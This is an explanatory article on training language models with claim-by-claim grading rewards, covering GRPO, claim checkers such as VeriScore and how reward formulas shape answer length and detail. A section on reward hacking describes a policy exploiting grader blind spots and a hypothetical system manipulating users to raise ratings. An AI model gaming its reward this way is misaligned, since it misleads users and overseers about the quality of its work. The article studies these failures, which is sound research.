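# Claim-by-claim and rubric-based grading as a reward for training language models

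## Training one model against a grader that judges its answers piece by piece

Claim-by-claim and rubric-based grading are ways to train a language model on tasks that have no answer key. A second system splits each of the model's answers into pieces, judges the pieces one at a time and combines the judgements into a single score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The pieces may be factual claims, the items of a written checklist (a rubric), or the steps of a mathematical proof.

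For example, a model might be asked for a short biography of a nineteenth-century botanist and write three paragraphs. The grading system extracts twenty separate statements from them, such as a birth year, a university and the name of an expedition. It runs a web search on each, finds support for fourteen, and returns a score of 14/20, or 0.7. A training program uses only that score, which doesn't identify the six statements that failed, to adjust the model's parameters very slightly before moving to the next request.

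In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) built a system of this kind at Meta and included biographies among the test questions. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with eight billion parameters, using the loop just described, though their reward has more terms than the fraction alone.

### Policy, grader and reward

In reinforcement learning, a program makes attempts, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to produce attempts like those that scored well, without needing to see a correct answer. The model being trained is called the *policy*. Here it writes its whole answer without handing parts of the task to helpers. The *grader*, which papers often call a "verifier", is the system that scores the answers, and the *reward* is the score.

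The objective in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which covers training on checked claims, is the standard one:

average reward − β × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is normally a frozen copy of the policy from before training. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's next-word probabilities have moved from that copy's, and β sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Together they form the *KL penalty*, which is meant to stop the policy from drifting into odd text that happens to score well.

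The penalty for diverging from the reference model is small at first. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, estimates the divergence at each token (a word or part of one) as q − ln q − 1, where q is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's, and multiplies the estimate by β = 0.04. If the two probabilities are equal, q is 1 and the penalty is zero. If the policy gives a token twice the probability that the reference model does, the estimate is 0.19 and the penalty is about 0.008. At ten times the probability, the penalty is about 0.056.

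*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), which trains on mathematics problems that a fixed rule can check, drops the penalty, while *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which rewards factual claims, keeps it. The difference makes sense because a drifting policy probably has less to exploit in a fixed rule, but two recipes are thin evidence of a pattern.

### Four answers to one prompt

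A reward of 0.7 may be excellent for an answer about an obscure botanist but poor for one about Napoleon, so each reward has to be compared with what could be expected for that prompt. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains another model, the critic, to predict the expected reward. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in the same 2024 paper, instead has the policy answer each prompt several times and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. This avoids training and storing a critic, but *OR Else* (2026) explains that the comparison is less informative when the group is small or its rewards vary little. DeepSeek drew 64 answers per question for a policy of seven billion parameters, while Chen and colleagues drew four.

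Suppose four biographies earn 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3. Their mean is 0.6. The *advantage* of an answer is its distance from that mean.

| Answer | Reward | Advantage | Advantage ÷ standard deviation | What the update does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | +0.3 | +1.34 | makes it more likely |
| B | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.45 | makes it slightly more likely |
| C | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.45 | makes it slightly less likely |
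| D | 0.3 | −0.3 | −1.34 | makes it less likely |

The update weights A and D three times as heavily as B and C, and a clipping rule limits how far a single update can move any token's probability. Answer C becomes less likely, even though half its claims may have been verified, because the policy's other answers to the same prompt scored higher on average. If all four answers had scored 0.5, every advantage would have been zero and the policy would have learned nothing about biographies from this prompt.

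The grader has judged twenty claims separately, but this basic form of GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage. A false birth date in answer A therefore becomes more likely along with the true statements around it. Training makes such errors less likely only over many prompts and groups, because answers with more of them score lower on average.

The fourth column shows DeepSeek's version, which divides each advantage by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.22. If the four rewards were instead 0.66, 0.62, 0.58 and 0.54, their spread would be a fifth as large, but the advantages after division would be the same. Differences that may be only noise in the grader therefore count as much as real ones. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) identifies this division as a source of bias between prompts, and identifies a second bias in GRPO's division by answer length.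 Each token in a bad 1,000-token answer is penalized a tenth as much as each token in a bad 100-token answer, which may be part of why answers grow longer in training. Chen and colleagues follow the corrected variant and use the plain differences in the third column.

### Where an answer key runs out

GRPO can use any numerical reward, which is why *Semantically-Aware Rewards for Open-Ended R1 Training in Free-Form Generation* (2025) applies it to open-ended writing. The difficulty is finding a reward that can be trusted.

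Answers in mathematics and programming are fairly easy to check. A typical reward, used in *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), is 1 if the policy's answer is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 if it is not. For code, a computer can run the program and check whether it produces the desired output. Neither check requires judging how the policy reached its answer.

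A biography has no reference answer in this sense. Two good biographies may have almost no sentences in common, and an otherwise excellent one may contain a single wrong date. People could check the answers, but Chen and colleagues cite an estimate of $4 per answer. They trained on about 4,000 prompts with four answers each, so checking every answer in one pass through the prompts would have cost around $64,000. Asking another language model whether the whole biography is accurate is cheap, but Chen and colleagues consider even the best models unreliable at this because these models make up facts themselves.

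Splitting an answer into separate claims gives the grader questions it has a better chance of answering. A web page may well settle whether a botanist was born in 1821, but no page settles whether the botanist's whole biography is accurate. Splitting also produces many more questions to check, which can make grading slow. Chen and colleagues started from VeriScore, an existing claim checker that took about two minutes per answer, or 22 days for 16,000 answers checked one after another. They ran the steps in parallel and cut the time to under five seconds per answer.

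### Factored cognition and factored evaluation

Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, had already met a harder form of this problem. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) asked how to train a system on tasks "beyond human scale", which no person can perform or reliably judge. One of their examples is comparing two designs for a public transit system, where the real results would take ten years to arrive. A person can still ask which design costs more, whom each would serve badly and what might go wrong, and can split those questions further, for instance by dividing cost into construction and maintenance. Combining the answers then requires value judgements, such as how much risk to accept for a given saving, which further splitting can't remove.

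In Christiano and colleagues' method, iterated amplification, a human answers a question with help from several copies of the model, each of which takes a subquestion. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the improved copies help with the next round. The experiments used five toy problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network, with a hand-written algorithm replacing the human. Christiano and colleagues said these experiments don't show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

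Ought, a nonprofit research group, took up that question under the name *factored cognition*. Ought (2018) described the approach as breaking the work of answering hard questions into small, mostly context-free pieces that people can supervise without knowing the big picture. *Factored Cognition* illustrates the ambition with a thought experiment. A person has fifteen minutes to answer a question, with help from 100 assistants who are each as able as that person and so fast that their answers come back at once. Each assistant also has 100 assistants, and so on down. The reader is invited to consider which questions the person still couldn't answer.

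According to Ought's *What we do and why* (2019), the group switched in March 2019 from breaking down tasks to breaking down the judgement of finished answers, which it calls *factored evaluation*. Instead of listing all the nouns in a sentence, for example, a participant might decide which of two proposed lists was better. Checking an answer is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. A method for telling better answers from worse ones also defines a reward, whereas a worked demonstration on its own only gives a model something to copy.

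Ought tested this with people. A judge had to say what a music reviewer thought of an album, but could read at most 650 characters of the review, which was not enough to read all of it. Two experts who had read the whole review gave competing answers, one honest and one meant to deceive. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started the same game again with a new judge. One strategy that came out of these games, "Claim Validation", was to split each expert's answer into distinct claims and demand evidence for every one, which is close to what a claim checker now does automatically. Ought did not think any of its strategies was sufficient alone. In a later test, Ought (2020), each judge saw a single step of an argument. This caught some bad arguments, but the results were brittle.

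Present-day graders resemble the proposal only in part. A claim checker like VeriScore splits an answer once, by a fixed procedure, and no opponent tries to mislead it. A patient person with a library could also check a biography. Training on biographies therefore tests the proposal on an easy case.

### Why split only in the grader

One could also divide the task itself whenever a user asks something. One copy of the model would plan the biography, others would write about the childhood and the expedition, and another would join the parts. Ought found that dividing any task of interesting complexity this way requires extremely large trees of subtasks. If every question leads to ten subquestions, three levels of splitting add 1,110 model calls per answer.

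Dividing a task can also make the result worse. The helper writing about the expedition does not know what the helper writing about the childhood has already covered. Errors also accumulate. If a conclusion depends on ten subanswers all being correct, and each has an independent 95% chance of being right, the conclusion holds about 60% of the time. Christiano and colleagues saw a mild version of this: the combined system was slightly less accurate on harder questions than the model was on the subquestions. They also acknowledged that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be far less efficient than solving it whole. The loss depends on the task, and may be small when the parts are truly independent.

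Judging suffers less from both troubles, at least where the pieces are facts. A checker can look up a birth year without having read the paragraph about the expedition. And when the reward is a fraction of twenty claims, one mistaken verdict moves it by 0.05 and leaves the rest standing. (A grader that fails a whole proof for one bad step has no such cushion.)

The grader splits answers into pieces, so the extra computation is needed only during training. To train a policy with 8 billion parameters, Chen and colleagues used 32 Nvidia H100 processors to run a claim checker built on a 70-billion-parameter model, as many processors as they used to update the policy. After training, the checker can be switched off, and the small model answers users in one pass. Iterated amplification also limits the extra computation to training. It roughly doubled the computation per training question, but the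 trained model discards the decomposition and may solve the problem quite differently. Ought likewise wanted to use models trained end to end for as long as people could evaluate their outputs.

This saving means the user receives an answer that no grader has checked. Training changes what the policy tends to write, but a given biography may still contain a false date.

### Reward hacking

Training against a grader also makes answers more likely when the grader mistakenly scores them too high. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward in ways that do not serve, or that harm, what the reward was meant to measure. Christiano and colleagues give a hypothetical example from outside text grading. A designer wants a system to benefit society in the long run but cannot measure that, so the designer rewards it for users' reported satisfaction. The two may go together for a while, but under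 heavy optimization the system may start to keep up fraudulent appearances or manipulate users into giving high ratings, which would raise the ratings without benefiting society.

The model can learn to exploit the grader without any intention to cheat. GRPO reinforces the trick if some of the answers in a group contain it and score above the group's mean. The result can look like success on a training dashboard. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on small budgets, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The KL penalty slows such a slide by penalizing every departure from the policy's starting point. But it depends only on distance, so it penalizes a move towards better biographies as much as an equally long move towards the grader's blind spots.

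## How an answer is split into claims and each claim is checked

A shorter text shows step by step how a claim checker arrives at a score like 14/20. Suppose the policy writes this about an invented botanist:

> Anna Keller was born in Basel in 1812. She joined an expedition to the Caucasus, where she collected more than 300 plants. Her drawings are a joy to look at.

A language model reads the paragraph and lists its *atomic claims*, statements that each carry one piece of information and that someone could check alone. The second sentence begins with "She", so the model replaces the pronoun with the name to make the claim usable as a search query. It takes no claim from the third sentence, which is an opinion. A program then sends each claim to a search engine, and a language model judges the claim against the results.

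| Extracted claim | What the search finds | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Anna Keller was born in Basel in 1812. | A museum page gives Basel, but 1821 | unsupported |
| Anna Keller joined an expedition to the Caucasus. | The same page describes the journey | supported |
| Anna Keller collected more than 300 plants in the Caucasus. | A herbarium catalogue lists 340 | supported |

A *supported claim* is one for which the checker finds confirming evidence. The number of supported claims, S, is also called the answer's *detail level*, and here it is 2. The total number of extracted claims, T, is 3. *Factual precision* is S/T, or 0.67, and the *hallucination rate* is 1 − S/T, or 0.33. The hallucination rate includes every claim that the checker could not confirm, even if the claim is true.

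The score also depends on how finely the model splits the answer into claims. If it had listed the birthplace and the birth year separately, S would be 3, T would be 4 and the precision would be 0.75, even with the same paragraph and evidence.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three checkers, all designed to evaluate finished models, established this procedure. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) was the first and checked biographies. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei and colleagues, 2024), covered a wider range of topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) followed later that year, and Chen and colleagues went on to use it for training.

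| | FActScore | SAFE | VeriScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it extracts | every piece of information | every piece of information, with vague references rewritten | only events and states that a reliable source could confirm |
| Evidence | the person's Wikipedia article | Google Search | up to ten Google results |
| Relevance test | by human annotators only | yes, for every claim | none |
| Statements that cannot be checked | count as unsupported | can lower the score, unless the relevance test removes them | dropped at extraction, or else unsupported |

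Min and colleagues chose such small units because whole sentences are often only partly right. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 pieces of information on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported ones. For instance, one sentence in a generated biography of Ylona Garcia named three television shows and was split into eight claims. Human annotators found support in Wikipedia for four of the claims, but none for her appearances in two of the shows. They marked the last two claims irrelevant because these only stated that the two shows were television shows, which matters little if she wasn't in them. The sentence therefore scored 4/8. The automatic version of FActScore has no "irrelevant" label and asks a language model only whether each claim is true or false. If the model accepted the two irrelevant claims, the same sentence would score 6/8.

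For each claim in a biography, FActScore retrieves five passages from the person's Wikipedia article. A claim that begins with "She" causes little trouble because the article is about one person. Giving the model that checks the claims these passages brings its results much closer to human judgments. Human annotators found 42.5% of the claims in biographies by InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, to be supported. ChatGPT's figure was 82% when it judged the claims from memory and 48% when it could read the passages.

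SAFE searches the whole web, so each claim had to be understandable on its own. It reused FActScore's extraction prompt and added two model calls per claim, one to replace vague references and one to test relevance. According to *HalluLens* (2025), SAFE used GPT-3.5 as its language model. Song and colleagues found the added calls slow, at 35 minutes per 100 claims with GPT-4, and the relevance test unreliable. On five texts, the test removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One wrongly removed claim gave the building dates of a Sicilian castle, in an answer to a question about beautifully decorated castles.

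VeriScore does this during extraction. The extracting model receives one marked sentence along with the question, up to three sentences before it and one after it, so it can fill in names as it extracts claims. It is instructed to skip opinions, advice, hypotheticals and personal stories. A verifiable claim describes a single event or state with the time, place and other details needed to identify it, which is why "born in Basel in 1812" stayed whole above. If one part of a claim fails the check, the whole claim fails.

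Song and colleagues had three people compare the lists of claims that SAFE and VeriScore extracted from 120 texts. They preferred SAFE's list in only 26 of 360 judgements. SAFE's lists included items such as "3.2 is a number" and four overlapping statements about Longwood House. The instructions asked for the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content. VeriScore was designed to produce such lists, so its large margin is unsurprising.

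For the verdict, VeriScore's model reads the title, link and short snippet of each search result. It doesn't open the pages. A claim can turn out supported, contradicted or inconclusive, but Song and colleagues merged the last two into "unsupported" because contradictions were so rare. An *unverifiable claim*, one that the evidence can neither confirm nor refute or that is too vague to check, can therefore meet two fates. It costs nothing if the extractor recognizes and drops it, and as much as a falsehood if the extractor lets it through. (This gives the policy a reason to be vague, which a later section takes up.)

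VeriScore remains in use with newer models inside it. *Only Say What You Know*, from May 2026, runs it with GPT-5.

### From two minutes to five seconds

*VeriFastScore* (Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports how long VeriScore takes to check an answer. An average answer in the paper's data had 14 sentences and yielded 23 claims, so VeriScore made 14 calls to the extracting model, 23 web searches and 23 calls to the verifying model. These 60 calls took about 100 seconds, mostly because they ran one after another.

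Most of that waiting is unnecessary. Each claim must be extracted before its search can start, and the search must finish before the verdict, but the claim about Keller's birth and the claim about the Caucasus do not depend on each other. Chen and colleagues sent all the sentences of an answer to the extracting model in one batch, started the searches without waiting for earlier ones to return, and sent the claims for verification in another batch. Eight copies of Llama-3.3-70B, spread over 32 GPUs, handled both extraction and verification. This setup cut the time per answer from about two minutes to less than five seconds. Running the calls in parallel doesn't reduce their number, so the shorter wait requires more hardware.

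Chen and colleagues used the fast version only for training and measured the final results with the original VeriScore, which relies on smaller, specially trained models. An improvement on both versions is some evidence that the policy hasn't merely learned the quirks of one Llama model. It is weaker evidence that the policy isn't benefiting from flaws in the procedure itself, since both versions search in the same way and neither tests relevance.

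Rajendhran and colleagues instead reduced the number of calls. They trained an eight-billion-parameter model to read a whole answer with about 4,000 tokens of search results and list every claim with its verdict in a single call. The searches use the answer's own sentences as queries, because the claims haven't been extracted yet. This method made checking 6.6 times faster. Its scores had a correlation of 0.80 with VeriScore's, although the model missed 15% of VeriScore's claims and gave another 18% the opposite verdict. GPT-4o, prompted with a few examples to do the same in one call, reached a correlation of only 0.33. The small model did better after training on thousands of answers that VeriScore had already split into claims and checked step by step, so the slow procedure was still needed to produce the training data.

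The correlation of 0.80 may also overstate how well the fast model would work as a source of rewards. Part of it probably comes from differences between prompts, such as whether the subject is famous or obscure, which would affect both checkers' scores. GRPO uses only the differences between answers to the same prompt, where the two checkers' scores may be less correlated.

### Running the checker again, with the same or different evidence

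*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reproduces five methods of training for factual accuracy and includes the most detailed test of VeriScore's reliability. When VeriScore ran twice on the same answers, it extracted identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. Some differences may be harmless rewordings, but others can change the score. Suppose an answer has 20 claims, 14 of them supported. If a second run merges two of the unsupported claims, precision rises from 0.70 to 0.74. That increase is as large as the gap between neighbouring answers in a closely matched group, and GRPO would train on it as if it reflected a difference in accuracy.

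Extraction also produces items that should not count. Two of the researchers independently read 300 extracted items and agreed that 24 were not claims. In one biography of a singer, VeriScore listed bare song titles as claims and marked them supported. In another, it counted "was a community leader" twice because the second copy had "an" instead of "a".

The choice of evidence changes the scores much more. Amatya and colleagues rechecked the same biography claims with the same verifying model, but gave it passages from the person's Wikipedia article instead of web results. Precision fell by about twenty points for every model that wrote answers of normal length. For the untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it fell from 35% to 14%, and the average number of supported claims per biography fell from 12.0 to 5.5. The Wikipedia passages supported only two fifths of the claims that the web results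 had supported. The ranking of the trained models also changed.

Part of the drop must come from facts that Wikipedia leaves out. In 2023, Min and colleagues took 30 claims that Wikipedia did not support, all about little-known people, and found support for three of them (10%) elsewhere on the web. Amatya and colleagues' counts imply a share closer to 30%, although they used an automatic checker for both sources. Their program also had to pick the right passages out of each article in 25-word windows, and may have missed some.

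*FactAlign* (2024) replaced SAFE's Google searches with Wikipedia searches and reported very little effect. Both this and the previous finding can be true, because *FactAlign* measured correlation, which stays high even if every answer loses the same share of its supported claims. The correlation was 0.93 for the number of supported claims and 0.82 for the number of unsupported ones.

The distinction matters for training because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward. If checking against Wikipedia lowered the precision of all four answers to a prompt by 0.2, their advantages would not change. But if one answer uses facts from the article and another uses equally true facts that appear only elsewhere, the first gets a higher reward, and the policy learns to write what the chosen source contains. The changed ranking in Amatya and colleagues' test suggests that this happens to some extent.

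A checker can also ignore its evidence. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) had GPT-4o-mini score short summaries against source documents from ConflictBank, a dataset that pairs facts from Wikipedia with false variants and includes articles altered to support those variants. Given an altered document, the model should give the higher score to the summary that matches it, even though that summary is false. In 3% of cases, it gave the higher score to the true summary, which the document did not support. The comparable error rate with unaltered documents was 0.2%. The effect is small, but it means that a verdict on a well-known fact may rest partly on the checker's memory.

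### Wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims

As part of an audit of VeriScore's verdicts, Amatya and colleagues read 300 claims from six models: the untrained Llama and five trained versions of it. The sample included similar numbers of accepted and rejected claims. The two annotators saw the same kind of evidence as the checker, but not its verdicts. They agreed with each other on 78% of the claims, so the task isn't easy for people either. Where they agreed, they confirmed 97% of the claims VeriScore had accepted, but only 65% of its rejections. In the other 35% of rejections, both annotators thought the evidence supported the claim.

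At these rates, if VeriScore accepts 14 of an answer's claims and rejects 6, about 0.4 of the accepted claims lack support and about 2.1 of the rejected ones have it. The answer scores 0.70 but would score about 0.78 if every claim were judged correctly. A uniform error would again do little harm in GRPO, but the share of rejections that are mistaken grows as the policy improves. The same figures imply that VeriScore rejects about 13% of supported claims and accepts about 10% of unsupported ones. If those rates stay fixed and the policy improves until 19 of its 20 claims have support, VeriScore will reject about 3.4 claims per answer, and about 2.5 of those rejections, or roughly three quarters, will be mistakes.

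Song and colleagues' examples suggest that some kinds of claim are mistakenly rejected more often than others. The claims that passed in their sample resembled encyclopedia entries, with wording close to that of a search result. Claims that connected two facts passed less often. For example, search results might confirm that Chuck Norris won a karate championship in 1968 and that he was famous as a martial artist, but not that the victory "solidified" his reputation. Explanations contain many such connections. Claims from answers to questions on a forum for simple explanations averaged 12 words, compared with 7 for FActScore's claims from biographies. Random mistakes would mainly slow training down, but a policy that learns from these verdicts may come to list facts and explain less. This is an inference from the pattern of errors, and neither study tested it by training a model.

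Search results often contain no answer, so reading them better would not remove the problem. Song and colleagues' annotators labelled 320 claims by hand and found 55% supported, 42% inconclusive and nine claims (2.8%) contradicted. For 15 of the inconclusive claims, the researchers then read the full web pages and searched further. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another, judged two too vague to check and could not settle the other 11. "Unsupported" therefore usually means that nobody found an answer. Amatya and colleagues also counted unsettled claims as unsupported, so even the 65% of rejections that their annotators confirmed include claims that may be true.

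The 97% is more encouraging for training, since a policy that invents facts will seldom get credit for them. But when Min and colleagues used ChatGPT to check claims against Wikipedia passages, it erred mostly by accepting unsupported claims. A second checker misjudged more individual claims, but its errors in the two directions largely cancelled out, so it estimated the average precision of some models more accurately. That helps when ranking models over hundreds of biographies, but a reward depends on the twenty or thirty claims in a single answer, where errors have less room to cancel out.

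The audit also provides little evidence of how reliable VeriScore remains when a model is trained against its verdicts. Only one of the six models had been trained this way, and for just 400 steps, about a tenth as long as Chen and colleagues trained theirs. A longer run would give the model more chances to find the kinds of false claim that VeriScore tends to accept.

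## Turning many verdicts into one reward

A claim checker returns two counts for each answer, the supported claims S and all extracted claims T, but GRPO needs a single number. The formulas for combining the counts differ most in how they treat uncertain claims. Some give a policy a higher reward for including a claim that is probably true, while others give it a higher reward for leaving that claim out.

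### When one more claim raises the reward

The simplest reward is factual precision, S/T. Suppose the policy adds a claim that the checker will accept with probability p. The total becomes T + 1 and the expected number of supported claims becomes S + p, so the expected reward rises if

(S + p)/(T + 1) > S/T

The inequality simplifies to p > S/T, so a new claim helps only if its chance of passing is higher than the fraction of existing claims that are supported. If 14 of 20 claims are supported, the new claim needs a chance above 70%.

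This rule favours very short answers, because a model can get the best average by making only the claim most likely to pass. *FactAlign* makes this objection to precision, and Chen and colleagues point out that one correct fact scores as well as fifty correct facts. Precision is also undefined for an answer with no claims, so the designer has to choose a value. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026), which covers the training of customer support agents, caps the precision of such replies at 0.6. A clarifying question can then score no higher on precision than a reply with three of its five claims supported.

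Chen and colleagues use a smoothed version, S/(T + 1), to avoid dividing by zero. By the same algebra, adding a claim raises the expected reward when p > S/(T + 1), which is a slightly lower threshold. An answer with no claims scores 0, so any first claim with some chance of passing is worth making. If every claim is supported, an answer with one claim scores 0.50, one with five scores 0.83 and one with twenty scores 0.95. Amatya and colleagues observe that at a fixed precision this reward always rises with the number of claims. The effect soon becomes small, though. At a precision of 0.8, going from 20 claims to 40 raises the reward only from 0.762 to 0.780.

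In all these conditions, p is the chance that the checker accepts the claim, not the chance that it is true. VeriScore wrongly rejects an estimated 13% of supported claims, so even a well-documented fact has about a 0.87 probability of passing. Adding that fact to an answer with a measured precision of 0.9 therefore lowers the expected score under S/T.

### Extra terms for detail and relevance

The full reward in Chen and colleagues' system has two more terms:

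S/(T + 1) + λ·ln(1 + S) + μ·W

W is 1 if a language model judges the answer better than a reference answer, and 0 otherwise. The judge is the starting model, before training, and it writes its own answer to the question before comparing the given answer with the reference. An answer that does not separate its reasoning from its final text in the required format gets −1 in place of the sum. Chen and colleagues tried λ at 0, 0.01 and 0.1, and μ at 0 and 0.1. Their main model uses λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, so its reward has no explicit term for detail.

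The logarithm makes each further supported claim worth less than the one before. The second adds 0.41λ and the seventeenth adds 0.057λ. Unsupported claims don't enter this term at all, which lowers the bar for adding a doubtful claim to

p > [S/(T + 1)] ÷ [1 + λ(T + 2)·ln((S + 2)/(S + 1))]

For an answer with 16 of 20 claims supported, adding another claim raises the expected reward if its probability of being supported is above 0.76 at λ = 0, 0.75 at λ = 0.01 or 0.68 at λ = 0.1. At λ = 0.1, the policy can therefore gain by adding claims that are clearly more doubtful than those it has already made.

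The relevance bonus, by contrast, depends on a single yes-or-no verdict on the whole answer. With μ = 0.1 and 20 claims, it adds about as much to the reward as turning two unsupported claims into supported ones. Once the judge prefers an answer, making it more relevant does not increase the bonus.

*FactAlign* rewards detail with a score called F1@K, which comes from the work on SAFE. The designer chooses K, the number of facts a user supposedly wants. For an answer with S supported claims out of T, recall is S/K, capped at 1. F1@K is the harmonic mean of recall and precision, which is close to the smaller of the two when they differ a lot. While S is below K, F1@K equals 2S/(T + K), and an extra claim with probability p of passing raises the expected score if p > S/(T + K). *FactAlign* uses K = 100, so an answer with 16 of 20 claims supported raises its expected score by adding any claim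 with more than a 13% chance of passing, even one that is probably false. Once S reaches K, recall can't rise any further and the threshold returns to roughly S/T, so whether the policy gains by guessing depends on the choice of K.

### All-or-nothing rewards

A reward can also give no partial credit. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) introduced one called Binary RAR (retrieval-augmented reward). Before training, a program collects up to ten web pages for each prompt and drops prompts with fewer than three. During training, it selects the eight passages most relevant to the policy's answer and gives them to a language model with the whole answer. The reward is 0 if the model finds any contradiction between the answer and the passages, and 1 if it finds none. One call to the model replaces separate steps for extracting and verifying claims, so this grader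 handled two to four times as many answers as one based on VeriScore.

In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) use a grader that extracts each claim from an answer and compares it with reference documents, which the policy may or may not have seen. The grader gives a reward of 1 only if the documents support every claim.

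Under either rule, adding a claim can never raise the reward. If the answer so far passes with probability q, and the new claim passes independently with probability p, the longer answer passes with probability qp, which is lower than q unless p is 1. An answer with twenty independent claims, each with a 95% chance of passing, has only a 36% chance of earning any reward.

The two rules treat unconfirmed statements in opposite ways. If the policy invents a detail about an obscure botanist and no retrieved page mentions it, Binary RAR gives full reward, while the claim-based rule gives 0. But the claim-based rule is more likely to fail a good answer because of a checker's mistake. At VeriScore's 13% rate of mistaken rejections, and if the errors were independent, a fully documented answer with 20 claims would pass only 6% of the time. Wang and colleagues' checker may do better, since it compares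 claims with a fixed set of documents rather than search results.

Something else has to stop the answers from shrinking, and in Binary RAR the KL penalty does this. When Chen, Asai and colleagues set its weight β to 0.001 in one comparison, the policy got the reward by giving very short answers. A weight of 0.003 prevented this. Wang and colleagues removed the KL penalty and subtracted two others, each with a weight of 0.2. The first penalizes formatting errors such as meaningless repetition. The second penalizes thin content, with a language model assigning a penalty of 1 to an answer that merely suffices, 0.5 to one with some additional information and 0 to a rich one.

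With this penalty, adding detail can again raise the expected reward. A bare answer that is certainly correct earns 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. If the policy adds enough detail to reach the middle level, and all the additions pass with probability p, its expected reward is p − 0.1, so the additions help if p is above 0.9. For a rich answer, p only has to be above 0.8, but all the additions still have to pass. If there are fifteen, each needs about a 98.5% chance of passing.

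An all-or-nothing reward also gives GRPO fewer groups in which answers earn different rewards. Before training, one of Wang and colleagues' two models wrote biographies free of unsupported claims only 1% of the time. At that rate, about 8% of groups of eight answers would contain a passing one. In the other groups, every answer would get the same reward, so every advantage would be zero. Wang and colleagues built their long-form training questions from trivia that the model had answered correctly in some but not all of eight attempts, which should produce more groups with mixed results.

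### Four answers scored by each formula

Suppose there are four answers to the same prompt. Answer A makes one claim, which is supported. Answer B makes 20 relevant claims, 16 of them supported. Answer C makes 40 claims, 34 of them supported, but many are off topic. Answer D makes five very general claims, all supported. Most users would probably want B. The table assumes that only B wins the comparison with the reference answer.

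| Answer | S/T | S/(T + 1) | Full reward, λ = 0, μ = 0.1 | Full reward, λ = 0.1, μ = 0.1 | Every claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 1 of 1 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.569 | 1 |
| B: 16 of 20 | 0.800 | 0.762 | 0.862 | 1.145 | 0 |
| C: 34 of 40 | 0.850 | 0.829 | 0.829 | 1.185 | 0 |
| D: 5 of 5 | 1.000 | 0.833 | 0.833 | 1.013 | 1 |

Plain precision puts B last. Smoothing moves A to the bottom, but B still ranks below C and D. The relevance bonus lifts B to first place at λ = 0, with a lead of 0.033 over C. At λ = 0.1, the detail term adds 0.356 to C (0.1 × ln 35) and 0.283 to B (0.1 × ln 17). The 0.072 difference exceeds B's lead, so C wins. The two tie at λ ≈ 0.045.

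The last column shows the claim-based rule without Wang and colleagues' penalties, which gives the single claim the same score as the five general ones. Binary RAR would also give A and D a 1, assuming no page contradicts a supported claim. B and C would get a 1 only if no retrieved page contradicts their unsupported claims. If the pages don't address those claims, all four answers earn 1 and the policy learns nothing from the group.

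Coming first isn't the only thing that matters, because GRPO makes every answer above the group's mean more likely. With λ = 0 and μ = 0.1, the mean is 0.756. B's advantage is +0.106, but C and D also have positive advantages, of +0.073 and +0.077, mostly because A pulls the mean down. The policy therefore moves towards off-topic detail and bland generalities as well as towards the good answer. (Later sections describe what trained models actually do with these openings.)

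### A checklist of facts the starting model knows

None of these formulas measures which facts are missing. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* identifies them by comparing the agent's reply with the one a human operator once gave the same customer. The grader removes the operator's unsupported claims, then measures how many of the remaining ones the agent's reply covers. An F1 score combines this coverage with the precision of the agent's claims. Biographies and most other open questions have no such reply to compare against.

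*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* describes KLCF, a method that builds a checklist from the starting model's own answers. The model answers each training prompt eight times, and a second model extracts the claims. A third model checks each claim against ten retrieved Wikipedia documents and labels it supported, refuted or undecided. The supported claims, minus duplicates and trivia, become the checklist for that prompt. The supported and refuted claims also serve as training data for a small model that estimates how likely a claim is to be true without looking anything up.

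During training, the grader marks each checklist item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. Three scores follow:

- recall = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted + missing)
- checklist precision = consistent ÷ (consistent + contradicted), or 0 if the answer touches no item
- truthfulness = the average of the small model's scores for all claims in the answer

The main experiments weight them ¼, ¼ and ½, and add smaller terms for general quality, format and length. To apply this to the four answers, suppose the checklist has ten items and the truthfulness model's score for each answer equals that answer's factual precision.

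| Answer | Consistent / contradicted / missing | Recall | Checklist precision | Truthfulness | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 / 0 / 9 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.775 |
| B | 8 / 1 / 1 | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.822 |
| C | 5 / 1 / 4 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.758 |
| D | 0 / 0 / 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.500 |

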